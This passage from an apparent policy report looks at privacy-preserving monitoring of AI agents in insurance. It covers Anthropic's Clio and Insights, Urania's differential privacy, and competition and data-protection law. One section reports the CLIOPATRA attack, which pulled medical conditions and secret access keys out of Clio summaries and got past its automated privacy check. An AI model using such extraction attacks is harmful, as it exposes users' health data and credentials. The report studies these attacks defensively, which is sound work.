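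Clio can find patterns across conversations, and it revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. For safety work like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. An insurer asked to contribute data to a similar system should find out whether it allows the same exceptions and who can use them.

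### Attacks on Clio and an alternative

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a locally run copy of Clio on real conversations mixed with invented medical ones. An attacker who already knew a few facts about a person could learn that person's illness in up to 65% of cases, and the answers it gave were almost always right. The success rate depended on which models ran the system. With Claude models, it fell as the number of conversations grew, to about 2% at 100,000. The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed an illness.

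A smaller test on invented coding requests is more relevant to companies. The attacker recovered a secret access key from 56 of 100 requests. If a leaked summary contained a connector's key, an attacker could use that key to access the same systems as with a stolen one.

Anthropic regards this kind of attack as possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because outsiders don't know in advance when Anthropic will sample conversations or what researchers will ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to a study might know these things, and argue that Clio's privacy therefore depends mainly on the attack being impractical.

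Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the studies on its own servers and gave the teams only the summaries and totals. The work was slow, and errors were hard to catch because no one could read the underlying conversations. For instance, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every one. A supervisor that used a model to classify insurers' incidents would also need to allow "nothing" as an answer.

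Before the release, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and couldn't. They did link one summary to a popular open-source tool, and Anthropic now plans to make such links less likely. This would protect users, but a supervisor looking for a faulty connector would want that kind of link. The pilot also excluded Anthropic's business customers, so supervisors can learn little from it about the agents that insurers deploy.

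*Urania* (2025) proposes a system like Clio with a formal guarantee of differential privacy. The system builds its summaries from keywords that are common enough in a group to be detected even after noise is added, so its privacy doesn't depend on a model removing every name. Google researchers report in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones without this protection, and they have built on Urania to study image requests.

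Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania. With an ε of 25, the attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio; with an ε of 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. Both settings protect privacy much less than an operator should accept, and stronger ones would make the summaries less useful. Even at these settings, they note, Urania covers noticeably fewer topics. Kairouz, a coauthor, works at Google, a rival of Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of Clio, but Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the team reported it.

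### What these methods cannot do

None of these methods can detect a false answer. If Firm A accidentally enters 21 agents instead of 12, the secure total will be 59. Abbe and colleagues argue that firms have little reason to lie when their numbers stay private, but accept that regulators would still need random inspections and penalties. Even so, a firm might understate its number because it fears that a high total will lead to stricter rules for everyone. To detect a false number, an inspector has to see the firm's actual records.

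These methods also can't trace an incident to its cause. A total of 50 agents doesn't show which of them ran the June version of a model, and noise can hide a small cluster of failures. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. The operator should still collect the details investigators need for serious incidents, under strict access rules, and use the more private methods for routine statistics.

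A dominant firm is hard to hide in a combined total. In the earlier example of four firms with 25 AI systems, one bank had all 18 of the systems from Supplier A. If the firms calculated that total with secret shares, the other three would know that they had contributed nothing and that all 18 belonged to the bank. Differential privacy could hide the bank's contribution only with enough noise to cover everything it might contribute. For 18 systems and an ε of 0.5, the noise would have a scale of 36, which is more than the 25 systems in the whole group. The operator should give such figures to the supervisor in confidence and leave them out of its publications.

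### Competition law

Insurers can break competition law by exchanging information even if they only want to make their agents safer. 2023 guidance from EU and UK authorities treats recent information about individual firms' prices, costs and plans as the most sensitive. Old or combined figures that don't identify a firm carry less risk. A report that 32 of 40 insurers use Model A is unlikely to help them coordinate prices, but a list of what each insurer pays for the model might.

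Joint tests need particular care. If forty agents each propose a payment for the same 1,000 claims, the results show how generous each insurer is. The supervisor should give each insurer its own errors and the sector's average, but not what competitors would have paid.

If a warning leads insurers to agree among themselves to stop using a supplier, a competition authority might treat that as a boycott. The operator can reduce this risk by describing the fault and letting each insurer decide what to do. For the same reason, a requirement that vendors name their models should come from the regulator, not from an agreement between insurers.

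Federal guidance for US healthcare once said that the authorities wouldn't normally challenge exchanges of price and cost data if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than 25%. Other industries copied these limits. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these limits no longer gives firms the same assurance, but they are still sensible precautions.

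### Legal protection for shared data

The 2015 US law that was close to expiring in November protects companies from some lawsuits, and from competition law, when they share signs of cyberattacks or ways to defend against them. This could cover a report about stolen connector tokens, but probably not a report that a model update made an agent misread dates, because nobody attacked anything. Renewing the law would therefore leave much of the information used in sector-wide monitoring unprotected.

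A 2005 US healthcare law provides a broader model. A hospital can send reports on safety problems to a registered patient safety organisation, and patients who sue the hospital usually can't obtain those reports, though they can still obtain their medical records. A similar law for AI agents could protect an insurer's analysis of a near miss while leaving the agent's original log available to a customer who had lost money.

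In the UK, financial regulators generally can't disclose confidential information about a firm without consent, except for purposes the law allows. The restriction also binds anyone who receives the information from them, but it doesn't cover summaries that don't identify anyone. If insurers sent near-miss reports straight to a non-profit operator, this protection might not apply, and the insurers would have to rely on a contract.

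Data protection law adds a further test if the records could identify customers or staff. Under draft EU guidelines, which Anthropic used to assess its releases, the test is whether someone could single out a person's record, match it with information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about that person. Truly anonymous data falls outside the EU's data protection rules. An activity log with the names removed would often fail, because the date, place and details of an accident may identify the claimant.
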